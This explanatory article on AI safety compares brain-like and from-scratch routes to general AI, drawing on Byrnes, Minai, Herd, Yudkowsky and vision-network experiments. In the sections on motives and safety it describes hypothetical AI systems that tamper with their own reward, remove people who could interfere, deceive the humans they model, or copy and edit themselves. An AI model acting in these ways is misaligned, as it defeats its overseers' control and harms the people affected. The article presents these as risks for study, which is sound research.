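# Biomorphic and de novo approaches to artificial general intelligence: how their risks differ

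## What are biomorphic and de novo AI, and which is today's AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. It could be biomorphic, meaning it copies how brains learn and develop, or de novo, meaning it is designed from scratch without using the brain as a model. People who study the dangers of AGI disagree about which approach is riskier. Some expect a machine that learns as animals do to be easier to understand and less likely to cause a catastrophe if its builders make mistakes. Others think a partial copy of a brain would be the least safe design, because it would be too messy to verify and might not have human motives.

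### Basic terms

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, defines AGI as AI at least as smart as humans in most or all facets of intelligence. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, wants a definition that also fits animals, and defines general intelligence as the ability of an autonomous agent to exploit its environment, productively and creatively, in almost every situation it meets. Minai's definition builds in some of the danger because it requires an AGI to act on its own behalf, whereas Eth's, which is closer to ordinary usage, could also cover a tool that waits for instructions.

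Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals and behavior its makers intend. Minai doubts that full alignment is possible, even in principle, because people do not share one set of values for a machine to match, and because an agent that keeps learning may drift from its original values. He would settle for "bounded alignment", meaning behavior that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time, which is about what people expect of one another and of trained animals.

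Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. The program acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the program adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. MuZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess, Go and Atari games this way. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that if MuZero's reward function always returned zero, the program would keep producing random outputs for ever. The brain's counterpart to the reward function is its set of innate drives, the built-in rewards such as relief from pain, food when hungry or pleasure in company.

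A system learns from scratch if all its useful knowledge comes from experience. Artificial neural networks usually do this, starting with random settings. Byrnes thinks the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, does too. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he describes it as more or less one randomly initialised learning algorithm, laid out in some 100 million similar units. He points out that the genome is small, and that the same brain design, unmodified, let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which had little to do with life on the African savannah. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides hold instead that people are born with specialised machinery for language, social life and other domains. Other researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that evolution has already partly trained the cortex by birth.

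Brains change with experience, but that does not show that they learn from scratch. Byrnes notes that a video game also changes the numbers in its memory as the player picks up objects, and nobody would call that learning from scratch. He also does not apply the idea to the whole brain. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), a long exchange with a blogger on AI and neuroscience, he argues that the hypothalamus and brainstem hold many small circuits that genes specify directly. One of them seems to detect human faces but actually responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

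### Three routes to AGI

Eth distinguishes three routes to artificial general intelligence. In the de novo route, programmers conceive of algorithms that yield intelligence. In the neuromorphic route, they study the human brain and adopt certain key features of its architecture, producing a machine that has some similarities to human brains but doesn't copy any particular person's. In whole brain emulation, technicians scan one person's brain, translate the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. The result should think much as that person did.

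Neuromorphic AI requires a better understanding of the brain's principles, while emulation requires a better understanding of its details, since an emulator might reproduce a circuit faithfully without knowing what it is for. The boundary is blurry, and a simulation of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between the two. Eth drew the distinction to compare safety and, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, ranked the neuromorphic route last.

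Few writers in this literature use the word "biomorphic". Most say "neuromorphic" or "brain-like", with varying meanings. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes defines brain-like AGI as AGI that uses the algorithmic tricks that let humans invent language and science and carry out large projects. His definition can include machines whose drives are nothing like a person's, but it explicitly excludes whole brain emulation. Minai proposes "BioAI" and "EvoDevoNeuroAI" for designs that borrow from evolution and childhood development as well as from the brain. Here "biomorphic" covers all of these, and "neuromorphic" keeps Eth's narrower meaning. Neither word refers to neuromorphic chips, which imitate the electrical behaviour of neurons. Byrnes and Cannell, who disagree about much else, both expect the first AGIs to run on ordinary processors.

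The purest de novo design is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI assigns a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*) to every program that could have generated its observations, where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights. No computer could carry out the full calculation, and Byrnes considers even the cut-down version, AIXItl, wildly impractical.

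Eth writes that safety researchers often picture de novo AGI either as an agent like AIXI or as an extension of existing machine learning. The label therefore covers both a design that draws nothing from biology and one that, on some accounts, draws on it heavily.

### The parts of biological resemblance

A machine can resemble an animal in its architecture, its learning rule, its drives, its body or its upbringing, and a designer can copy any one of these without the others.

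AI has borrowed from biology most openly in its architecture. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One of the most common, ReLU, outputs max(0, *s*) for a sum *s*, so negative sums become zero. Antikythera's *Learning* traces this to neuroscience, since a real neuron either fires or stays silent and its firing rate cannot fall below zero. The function's bend at zero also keeps a stack of layers from collapsing into a single weighted sum. Convolutional neural networks were for years the standard tool for recognising images. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, lists them among the things neuroscience inspired in AI because they mimic the processing stages of the visual system. Their early layers pick out edges in small patches of an image, and later layers combine the edges into shapes and objects.

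The likeness is much weaker in how the weights get their values. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation. The procedure measures the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it. For a weight *w*, an error *L* and a small step size *η*, the update is

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*.

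Brains very probably do not learn by backpropagation. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that it does not fit the brain's anatomy and physiology, particularly in the cortex. A standard objection is that the backward pass uses the strength of every forward connection in its calculation, while synapses mostly carry signals one way.

Temporal difference learning, a rule from reinforcement learning, has a better claim to biology. It compares the reward a system expected with the reward it got plus what it now expects:

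*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the reward just received, *V* the estimate of future reward in the old situation *s* and the new one *s*′, and *γ* a discount for delay. A positive *δ* means that things are going better than the system predicted. Neuroscientists later found dopamine cells whose firing tracks a quantity much like *δ*, and Byrnes cites the rule as an arguable case of AI researchers reinventing something that brains already had.

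Even a machine with exactly the brain's learning rule need not have an animal's drives, because its programmers choose the reward function. Minai thinks any AGI will need drives, of which self-preservation is the most basic and curiosity is nearly as basic. He contrasts animals with language models, which he calls passive. More specifically, Byrnes and Cannell would both like to understand human social instincts well enough to write them into an AI's source code. They differ on how much work that would take. Byrnes expects something like 30 separate innate reactions, and guesses that Cannell expects about five.

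Researchers disagree more sharply about how much the body matters. Minai holds that intelligence arises from an agent's entire "specific form", from limbs down to cells and molecules, as it interacts with its surroundings. The research paths in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024) include building sensory and motor systems that imitate animal bodies, as well as recording from brains. Minai thinks detailed simulation of an animal is coming within reach for a fruit fly but is prohibitively difficult for a rodent, let alone a person. Byrnes doubts that a full body matters much, citing Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. He adds that if some aspect of having a body does turn out to be essential, programmers can supply a virtual body.

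The idea of raising a machine like a child goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing suggested that researchers build something like a child's mind and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, a view that favours learning from scratch. In Minai's version, developers train an AI in stages of growing perceptual and behavioural complexity and teach it values suited to each stage.

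Existing and proposed systems combine these features in different ways. Some robots now run on vision-language-action models, which extend a language model to control a machine's movements, so they have bodies but learn in an unbiological way. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would have the brain's learning algorithm and perhaps nothing else. An emulation would inherit nearly every feature, including the upbringing of the person it was modelled on. Anyone arguing about the safety of "brain-inspired" AI therefore has to specify which feature the argument depends on. An argument that depends on compassion doesn't apply to a machine that copies only the wiring of the visual cortex.

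### Where language models fit

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, start as networks of artificial neurons with random weights. In the first and longest phase of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, split into short pieces called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error is −log *p*. Gradient descent, described above, reduces this error through a vast number of small changes to the weights. After pretraining, the network can continue a text much as a person might. Developers then train it further by reinforcement, rewarding answers that human raters or another AI prefer and answers that a program can verify, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests.

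A language model is a de novo system by Eth's definitions, because nobody arrived at it by studying the brain and transferring its key features. Minai likewise describes the approach behind these models as statistical and decision-theoretic rather than biological. Their layers are regular and repetitive, gradient descent sets their weights, and pretraining involves neither hunger nor a body. Their training is also not much like a childhood, since a toddler learns to speak from a tiny fraction as many words, while doing things and seeing what happens.

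However, people wrote most of the text that the models learn from, and it carries their arguments, manners, jokes and grudges. Eth's 2017 scheme has no category for a system that has a non-biological mechanism but learns from human material. A language model resembles people because it copies their behaviour, whereas an emulation copies the machinery that produces that behaviour. The language model may or may not develop similar machinery as it learns.

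Byrnes builds his classification on this difference. He observes that pretraining turns the fact that the next letter is "a" directly into the behaviour of writing "a" in that context. He finds nothing comparable in people, because hearing a word gives the brain a sound to interpret, while saying it requires commands to the larynx and mouth, and there is no simple translation from one to the other. On his account, people imitate each other because they want to. Someone who sees an admired friend take up skateboarding becomes more likely to try it, but less likely if they see someone they despise doing it.

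Byrnes classes brain-like AGI as "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, the actor chooses what to do, and a learned model of the world lets the system try out plans before acting on them. The system's plans, and the history of reward behind them, explain its skilful behaviour. Byrnes attributes 99% of a language model's skilful behaviour, by contrast, to the fact that a human would have produced similar output in similar circumstances. He therefore expects the two kinds of system to have very different motives, and he considers brain-like AGI closer to MuZero than to any chatbot.

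The 99% is a guess, and Byrnes supports it with an example that he calls somewhat made up. Suppose a user asks for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights might produce it with probability 10^(−50). Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, reinforcement from human or AI preferences to 1%, and reinforcement from checkable answers to 30%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributes about 156 of roughly 164 bits. That is 95%, a little below Byrnes's figure but consistent with his argument. To a user, however, the model fails 999 times in 1,000 before reinforcement and succeeds almost one time in three afterwards. So even on Byrnes's numbers, reinforcement makes most of the difference between a useless assistant and a useful one, while pretraining explains why a correct proof was among the likely outputs at all.

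The proportions are also shifting. Byrnes allowed in 2025 that his rule of thumb might fail if developers scaled up reinforcement enough, and said that he would then worry more about deception in language models. He restated the division in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence: an AI can achieve impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about the future it wants. A commenter on that essay replied that reinforcement already accounts for a growing share of training, so that earlier papers playing down its role may not stay relevant for long. The objection has force. A language model that owed most of its ability to reward would have moved some way towards Byrnes's other category, with human text as its starting point. (Byrnes also thinks that imitation sets a ceiling on what language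 models can achieve, which is a separate and more contested claim.)

Cannell draws the line between biomorphic and de novo AI differently. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he treated the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as evidence that the brain is a similar kind of general-purpose learner. He pointed to networks whose internal representations resemble those in the corresponding regions of the cortex. On this view, today's AI is already brain-inspired, and the missing pieces are modest. A more recent model of the cortex from a University of Oxford group supports this view. It suggests that the cortex's layers may suit self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own input. Pretraining on text is one example. The model makes testable predictions, but it shows only that the cortex could work this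 way.

Byrnes accepts part of this. He includes self-supervised learning among the ideas that AI researchers may have reinvented, and he also suspects that there may be only one practical way to build a general learner. But he points out that AI took distributed representations and adjustable weights from neuroscience, so the resemblance between the two fields is not independent confirmation of either. Minai adds that the matches between networks and brains typically concern a single sense, such as vision. More recent history also supports the sceptics. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, describes many of the developments behind AI's current success as departures from neuroscience and predicts more of them.

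Much of the disagreement is about which level of description to use. At the level of neurons and prediction, a language model somewhat resembles a brain, though less than a convolutional network does. Byrnes cares most about where a system's abilities and desires come from, and in that respect a language model is unlike any animal. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a brain-like AGI would behave well, because that behaviour may come from imitating human text, which the brain-like AGI would not have done. Its bad behaviour is also weak evidence about a brain-like AGI, unless reinforcement produced it, since reinforcement is the part of training that the two designs share.

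## Why might an AI that learns as animals do be easier to understand?

If the behavior of chatbots is only weak evidence of how a brain-like AGI would behave, forecasts need another basis. Defenders of the biomorphic approach would use what we know about people and animals. Everyone has a lifetime's practice at predicting what other people will do, and psychologists have added a century of research. Defenders hope that much of this knowledge would apply to a machine that learns and wants things roughly as animals do. We have no comparable body of knowledge about machines designed from scratch.

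Researchers usually warn against this kind of reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines anthropomorphism as the natural human tendency to project human-like qualities onto non-human things. This tendency has practical consequences with AI, because people act on the systems' suggestions and judge those suggestions much as they would a colleague's.

### The argument

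In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued that reasoning from human behaviour is appropriate and even crucial for neuromorphic AGI, unlike other kinds. By neuromorphic AGI they meant a system that imitates the essential computations of human cognition, built by reverse-engineering the brain. They thought such reasoning suited it because its designers would have started from a model of human cognition and would use one to assess the result. They used the term broadly enough that a note in the paper describes DeepMind's deep learning methods as neuromorphic. In a later essay, Jilk asked for a machine that is neuromorphic throughout, not only in how it perceives, and that people bring up much like a child.

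Minai reaches a similar view from biology. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that people cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat, only what it would be like for a person to live as a bat does. Minai accepts this, but he thinks people still understand bats quite well, because bats get hungry, avoid danger and look after their young, all of which people recognise. He expects AGI agents to be far harder to understand than any animal unless their designers deliberately make them less alien.

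Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. People predict and explain one another largely by using their own minds as a model.
2. This works because people have drives, bodies and a history in common. It works less well on animals, with which people have less in common, but it still works.
3. Engineers could give a biomorphic AI some of these common features, above all the drives and the way of learning. A de novo AI would have few or none of them.
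4. People would therefore understand a biomorphic AI better than a de novo one.
5. An AI that people understand better is safer, because they can foresee its dangers and can teach and correct it.

Understanding an AI can mean at least three things: predicting what it will do, explaining what it is after, or reading the computation inside it. Each is possible without the others. Anyone can explain that a chess program is trying to win, but few can predict its next move. A dog's owner may be able to predict when it will bark without knowing whether it barks from fear or excitement. A programmer can read every line of a short program without being able to tell whether it will ever stop.

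If people understand others by using their own minds as a model, a biomorphic AI's behaviour would be easier to predict and its motives easier to explain. This doesn't imply that its internal workings would be easier to read, since people understand each other without examining each other's brains. The argument that understanding an AI makes it safer is vaguer, and its strength depends on which of these kinds of understanding the builders have.

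### Predicting behaviour

Minai's evidence is a scale of familiarity, with other people at the top. People share the same biology and much the same experiences, and the brain's mirror system represents actions a person sees in the same terms as actions the person performs. Animals come lower, but people can understand why a bird flies away when someone approaches or a bee stings when someone swats at it, because evolution has given people similar drives to flee danger and fight back. AGI agents come at the bottom because they may have different sensors, different needs and nothing like kinship or ageing, and they could copy or rewrite their own minds. Minai adds that they might be as strange to one another as they are to people.

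Much of that strangeness would remain in a biomorphic design. A program with an animal's drives still runs on chips and has no natural lifespan, and its owner can still make ten thousand copies of it overnight. Minai proposes bringing its architecture, internal representations and drives closer to those of animals, which removes only some of the differences. He also concedes that decades of research have given only limited insight into the minds of rats and chimpanzees. Those animals have far more in common with people than any program will. If the method yields only limited insight into a chimpanzee, engineers who apply it to a biomorphic AI may learn that the AI is frightened without learning much about what it will do next.

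Speed is a further difficulty. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that Bostrom made the same argument for whole brain emulation, saying that people and emulations could reason about each other as people already do. The paper's reply is that people may not be able to reason about a mind that runs much faster than their own. An emulation running a thousand times as fast as its original would go through almost three years of thought in a day, so someone who knew it well on Monday would be dealing with a person almost three years older on Tuesday. The same would hold for a biomorphic AI that kept learning at that rate.

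The best-known argument against anthropomorphism is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2008) *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, which begins by explaining why empathy works. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only one organism in 2^10, or 1,024, will have the whole adaptation, so evolution has little to select. Complex machinery can evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has nearly all the parts. People therefore share the same mental machinery and can predict one another by consulting their own brains.

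Nothing guarantees that other kinds of AI would be as easy to understand. Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds, on which humanity is a tiny circle inside a slightly larger circle of biological life. The rest of the map contains minds that engineers might design. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, and he concludes that the space of minds is too large for anthropomorphism to be a legitimate way of reasoning. The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying possible minds in 1984, and in *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treated minds as equivalent to software and concluded that there are infinitely many.

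Yudkowsky also thinks that people cannot easily stop themselves from picturing a machine as a person. He cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996), whose subjects firmly believed that God can be in several places and attend to several things at once. The subjects read stories in which God, for example, saves people from drowning. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they described a God who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors and effectors on every square centimetre of the Earth. They knew Uncomp was a machine but still gave it the same human limits, though significantly less often.

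This argument is a convincing reply to anyone who claims that an AI will be like us because it is intelligent. It is much less effective against Jilk and his colleagues, who start from a biological blueprint. They are discussing a small region of the space of possible minds, close to human minds, and Yudkowsky's own explanation of why empathy works implies that it should work there too, if the copy is good enough. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written widely on AI, objects to "unconditional" anthropomorphism, the assumption that any sufficiently capable system must resemble an animal. He writes that AI systems could be like people, but that nothing constrains them to be. He adds that the standard model of a rational agent is itself anthropomorphic, because theorists invented it as an idealised human being. So some forecasts about de novo AI also rest on a comparison with human beings,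 though a less obvious one.

A "good enough" copy of a brain may still lack an important human trait. Yudkowsky's arithmetic about genes illustrates the risk. If a trait such as sympathy depends on ten interlocking parts, and engineers have a 90% chance of getting each part right, they will get all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9^10). In the other cases, they may build a machine that resembles a person in nine respects out of ten but lacks the trait altogether. Its users would still interpret its behavior as they would a person's, and the close resemblance would make them confident in doing so. Users could at least see that a plainly alien machine was alien, although the Uncomp experiment suggests that this would protect them less than one might expect.

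Language models raise a different problem for the argument, because they are de novo systems, yet comparing them with people often helps predict their behaviour. The blogger Sean Goedecke (2026) gives the example of teams of AI agents in which some plan, others carry out the plans, and some argue or refuse to cooperate. Someone who thinks of the agents as broadly human-like would expect all of this, whereas someone who thinks of them as ordinary computer programs would need a new theory for each behaviour. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar argument in Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026). He considers the chance that AIs are sentient vanishingly small, but largely agrees with a commentator known as Roon, who wrote that thinking of AIs as "guys living in computers" would prepare people for the future better than avoiding anthropomorphism at all costs. Cowen compares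 this to Milton Friedman's approach to economics, in which a model is useful if it predicts well, even if its assumptions are false.

If Goedecke and Cowen are right, training a system on enough human writing can make it fairly predictable by analogy with people, without any copying of the brain. That undermines the claim that de novo AI would have few or none of the relevant features, at least for the kind of de novo AI that people use most. The claim still holds for systems like MuZero, which learned its games without human examples. Neither writer measured how much human-likeness improves prediction, and finding out would require experiments.

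A bolder defence of anthropomorphism appears in a comment on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, an essay on forecasting machine learning that warns against relying too heavily on analogies with people. The commenter argued that AGI is by definition an artificial system that thinks, and that humans are almost the only other things that think, so AGI is the one case where the analogy is justified. The commenter also credited this outlook with predicting the success of deep learning and the need for long training. Both predictions concern abilities, however, and a system may need years of training, as a child does, and still end up with goals that no child has had.

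### Explaining motives

Ease of understanding is the strongest point in favor of biomorphic AI, and the argument for it starts with the reward function. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes uses "Steering Subsystem" to mean the small part of the brain that holds the innate drives. The rest, more than 90% of the brain, learns from scratch. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its counterpart to the Steering Subsystem, so they could read it line by line and know, in principle, where each of the machine's desires ultimately came from.

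Programmers can read the reward function of a de novo agent trained by reinforcement as easily as that of a biomorphic one, but people already know something about how hunger, curiosity or a liking for company affects behaviour over a lifetime. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) takes the core of the 2017 argument to be that knowledge of human drives would help designers anticipate dangers and plan the system's training.

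Satiation is a good example. A hungry animal eats and then stops, and *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* recommends rewards that fade in the same way once the system has satisfied them. Suppose an agent's reward equals the number of paperclips it has made. It always gains by making another. If its reward is instead min(*n*, 100), where *n* is the number of paperclips, the hundred-and-first adds nothing. People know from their own experience what a drive of that shape does, and can say roughly when it will stop mattering. (The analogy is not perfect. An agent with a capped reward might still go to absurd lengths to make certain that it really had made a hundred.)

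But drives are only where motives start. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2019), a chapter by Herd, Read and colleagues, who also wrote the 2017 paper, points out that in people anything that predicts a reward tends to become rewarding in its own right. Temporal difference learning, described above, shows how this can happen. Suppose a light comes on, then a bell rings, then food worth 1 arrives, and the discount *γ* is 0.9. At first only the food has any value. After enough repetitions the prediction error *δ* shrinks to zero at every step, which happens when the bell is worth 1 to the animal and the light 0.9.

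People come to want money, redecorated kitchens and rare stamps through a longer chain of the same kind. Herd and colleagues note that people pursue such things while their neighbours go hungry. The researchers do not want artificial agents to change their goals as unpredictably as people do. Knowing the innate drives helps explain afterwards why someone collects stamps, but nobody could have deduced the hobby from those drives.

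Herd and colleagues think that fixing the goals in advance to stop them from spreading leads to a different kind of surprise, which they call representation drift. In an example they take from earlier work, programmers want an agent to make as many diamonds as possible, and they define a diamond by its arrangement of carbon atoms. When the agent learns about quarks and revises its model of matter, it may no longer interpret "carbon atom" as the programmers did. A goal such as human happiness is far harder to define, and an agent that began by pleasing people in ordinary ways might conclude that forcibly giving them heroin works better.

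People seem to cope better with such upheavals because things they first valued for the sake of another goal come to matter in themselves. A Christian who loses their faith, for example, usually still believes in helping the poor. For this reason, Herd and colleagues judged in 2019 that a human-like motivation system would be both easier to build and safer. But they also warned that an agent that seeks reward as people do may tamper with its own reward system if it gets the chance, much as people take drugs. A superintelligent agent might then remove anyone who could interfere. On their account, any motivation system that designers choose carries some risk of surprises.

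Jilk calls his approach a "devil you know" strategy, because people know far more about the moral development of children than about that of an alien architecture. Yet he concedes that people do not and cannot know what goals such an AGI would have, any more than they know what goals their children will have as adults.

Comparing a biomorphic AI to a child is more reassuring than it should be. Parents do not know whether a daughter will become a nurse, a nun or a swindler, but they can be fairly sure that she will want something other people have wanted, because she was born with human drives. The same would be true of a biomorphic AI only if its drives closely matched human ones, which is much of what a safety argument would have to show.

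People can also easily reason their way to that match without noticing. Yudkowsky describes old science fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. Asked why an insect would desire her, the illustrator might answer that an advanced insect would realize that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell and re-engineer itself to like it. This answer assumes the preference it is supposed to explain. Someone makes the same mistake if they expect an AGI without human social instincts to discover the value of kindness as it matures, simply by thinking about it.

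### Reading internal workings

A copy of a brain can work without anyone knowing why. *Neuromorphic AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, says that the makers of such a system need to understand its inner workings only well enough to simulate them.

In theory, de novo design has the advantage here. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Yudkowsky explains that chips still multiply reliably because engineers use only designs they understand. Similarly, civil engineers need to show only that a particular bridge will bear 30 tons, not predict the strength of every possible structure. A team building an AGI from scratch could choose parts it understood, while a team copying the brain would have to use the parts evolution produced.

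Hardly anyone builds AI like that. Engineers choose the overall layout of a language model, and training sets its billions of weights. Yudkowsky already complained in this chapter that early researchers who expected intelligence from networks trained by backpropagation had more in common with alchemists than with civil engineers. For now, the choice is between two kinds of learned network, and neither comes with a description of what its parts do.

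Some people hope that a brain-like AGI would be easier to interpret than a de novo one. Byrnes has spoken to a number of people who think interpretability would more or less solve the safety problem for brain-like AGI, and in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) he gives four reasons to doubt this. His doubts concern the AGI's learned world-model, which he pictures as an enormous collection of unlabeled entries.

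Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Byrnes gives the example of a charismatic salesperson, who relies on thousands of small habits of timing and tone that nobody could write down. Researchers would struggle to study millions of entries carefully. At ten minutes each, a million entries would occupy one person for about 83 working years. A brain-like AGI also keeps learning as it runs, so its operators would have to stop it repeatedly to check its current beliefs and goals. A firm that did this would lose to a careless competitor that let its own AGI run at full speed.

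The salesperson's habits and the number of entries are problems for any large learned system. Automated tools might ease the second problem, though someone would still have to read the explanations they produce. Competition would also put developers who take slow precautions at a disadvantage, whatever the machine's design. Constant change, however, is a problem specific to brain-like AGI. Once a language model has been trained, its weights do not change unless somebody retrains it, so researchers can examine the same network for months. An animal-like learner would change substantially within a week. Language models will lose this advantage if developers add continual learning to them, as many would like to.

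Byrnes calls the comparison a red herring, because all four problems would remain even if a brain-like AGI's world-model were easier to interpret than a language model's. He is right that interpretability alone cannot make a brain-like AGI safe. But the comparison still matters to someone choosing which kind of AGI to build, and on the evidence he gives, it does not favour the brain-like design.

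Minai defends animal-like AI, but he thinks that analysing a network's internal representations gives only indirect and incomplete information about alignment. He expects AGI to consist of very large systems that motivate themselves and never stop learning, and he thinks such analysis will probably become infeasible for them. He relies instead on people's familiarity with the systems, and asks whether developers could keep to a limited set of well-understood standard models, something like species, so that what people learned about one individual would apply to the rest. This is a good idea, and it would help even where the likeness to animals fails. But it has little to do with biology, because a few standard de novo designs would work as well.

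### From understanding to safety

In his 2025 post *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Seth Herd, the second author of the 2017 paper, says that he still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions", which he had only half endorsed at the time as a compromise with his co-authors. In the discussion below the post, he calls the framing inadequate for aligning even fairly human-like AGI. He gives two reasons.

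An AGI that learns as animals do would probably lack human prosocial instincts, because these are hard to reverse-engineer. Herd refers to Byrnes's long and, as he puts it, lonely attempt to do so, which includes *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. People are also not well aligned once they leave their usual social setting, and an AGI would never have been in it. Asked about genocide and slavery, Herd says that a few instigators are psychopaths, many others talk themselves into convenient beliefs about the victims, and ordinary people go along because their families would suffer if they refused.

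His reasons weaken different parts of the case. If engineers cannot reproduce the social instincts, then a biomorphic AI lacks the features that were supposed to make it familiar, and people will misjudge it where they trust their intuitions most. If engineers can reproduce them, people may understand the machine very well, but that does not make it safe. For example, historians can explain in detail why neighbours turned on one another, and many of the victims expected it.

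Minai wants people and AGI agents to have workable theories of each other's minds, because he expects this to lead to communication, cooperation and a tolerance for correction. But an agent that models people well can also deceive them well, and Minai acknowledges that the abilities that make an agent useful would also allow it to deceive, disobey and do harm.

Herd still finds the comparison with people useful as a warning. He points out that humans know what situation they are in, pursue goals stubbornly, act unpredictably, deceive one another and are sometimes very dangerous, which are the properties that worry people about AGI. He weakly believes that thinking of AGI as human-like does more good than harm, provided people remember that it will probably lack the instincts that keep most humans decent. This kind of anthropomorphism helps people take the danger seriously, but it gives them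 no reason to think the biomorphic route is safer.

Learning as animals do would make an AI easier to understand only for particular drives in particular circumstances. Where engineers have copied a drive and checked that the copy behaves like the original, experience with people and animals should help them guess what the machine will seek and how it will react to things that animals also meet, such as pain, novelty, company or a threat. A de novo agent with an unfamiliar reward function offers no such advantage. But no animal has ever been able to copy itself, edit its own rewards or think a thousand times faster than its keepers. Mistakes about an AGI would do the most harm if it could do these things, and a biomorphic AGI that could do them would be nearly as unfamiliar as any other.

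## Do experiments show that human-like systems are more predictable?

No experiment has compared a biomorphic AGI with a de novo one. Researchers have instead studied much smaller systems, mostly networks that recognise objects in photographs, and asked whether the ones that resemble people or brains work more reliably. Reliability is not quite the same as predictability. If a network labels even unusual pictures as people do, anyone can predict its answer by looking at the picture. But a network could make regular mistakes that its users learn to expect, and one that gets every picture right may still be unpredictable on questions nobody knows the answer to.

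### Similar judgements and reliable performance

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, explain why it might matter how a machine categorizes the world by imagining a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. Although they live in the same physical world, the alchemist would learn little from watching the chemist's experiments, because he divides substances up in the wrong way.

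They measure how human-like a network is with questions of the form "is *a* more like *b* or more like *c*?" The more often its answers match people's, the more human-like it is. They call this representational alignment. It concerns how a system groups things and does not directly involve its goals.

Their theory treats learning as a conversation. Alice can see a new object, and Bob has to work out where it belongs from her answers to such questions. Suppose Bob sorts the world differently, so that a fraction *ε* of her answers are wrong from his point of view. Information theory gives the amount he learns from each answer, in bits:

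*C* = 1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*).

If *ε* is 0, Bob learns one full bit. If it is 0.1, he learns about 0.53 bits, and if it is 0.5, he learns nothing, because Alice's answers are no better than coin tosses. At 0.9 he again learns about 0.53 bits, because he can reverse whatever she tells him. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, in which systems that are very similar to people or very different from them learn well from a few human examples, and those in between learn badly.

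Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision networks, all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured how human-like each network was by comparing it with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 participants. They then compared the five most human-like networks, the five least human-like and the five closest to the average on pictures chosen to be difficult. The figures below are the percentages of pictures that each group labelled correctly at the first attempt.

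| Test pictures | Most human-like | Average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most networks | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

The groups ranked in the same order under two other measures of similarity to humans, but with smaller gaps. The most human-like networks were also the best at learning new categories from a few examples.

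These differences are striking, but they come from 15 networks chosen for being extreme or average, and the percentages aren't adjusted for each network's ordinary accuracy. With that adjustment, across all 491 networks, the correlation between robustness and distance from average likeness to humans never exceeded 0.24, which means that distance accounted for less than 6% of the remaining variation. It accounted for about 20% in learning from a single example. The U-shape was clearer for learning from few examples and for unfamiliar styles of picture than for photographs that most networks misclassify.

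The theory may not explain the left-hand side of the U either. It puts the low point at chance agreement with people, but in the experiment the low point was near the average network. Unless the average network agreed with people only by chance, the least human-like networks were probably not reversing human judgements in the way that would help Bob. The BEiT family of networks scored very low on likeness and very high on learning from few examples, so part of the pattern may reflect that family's particular strengths.

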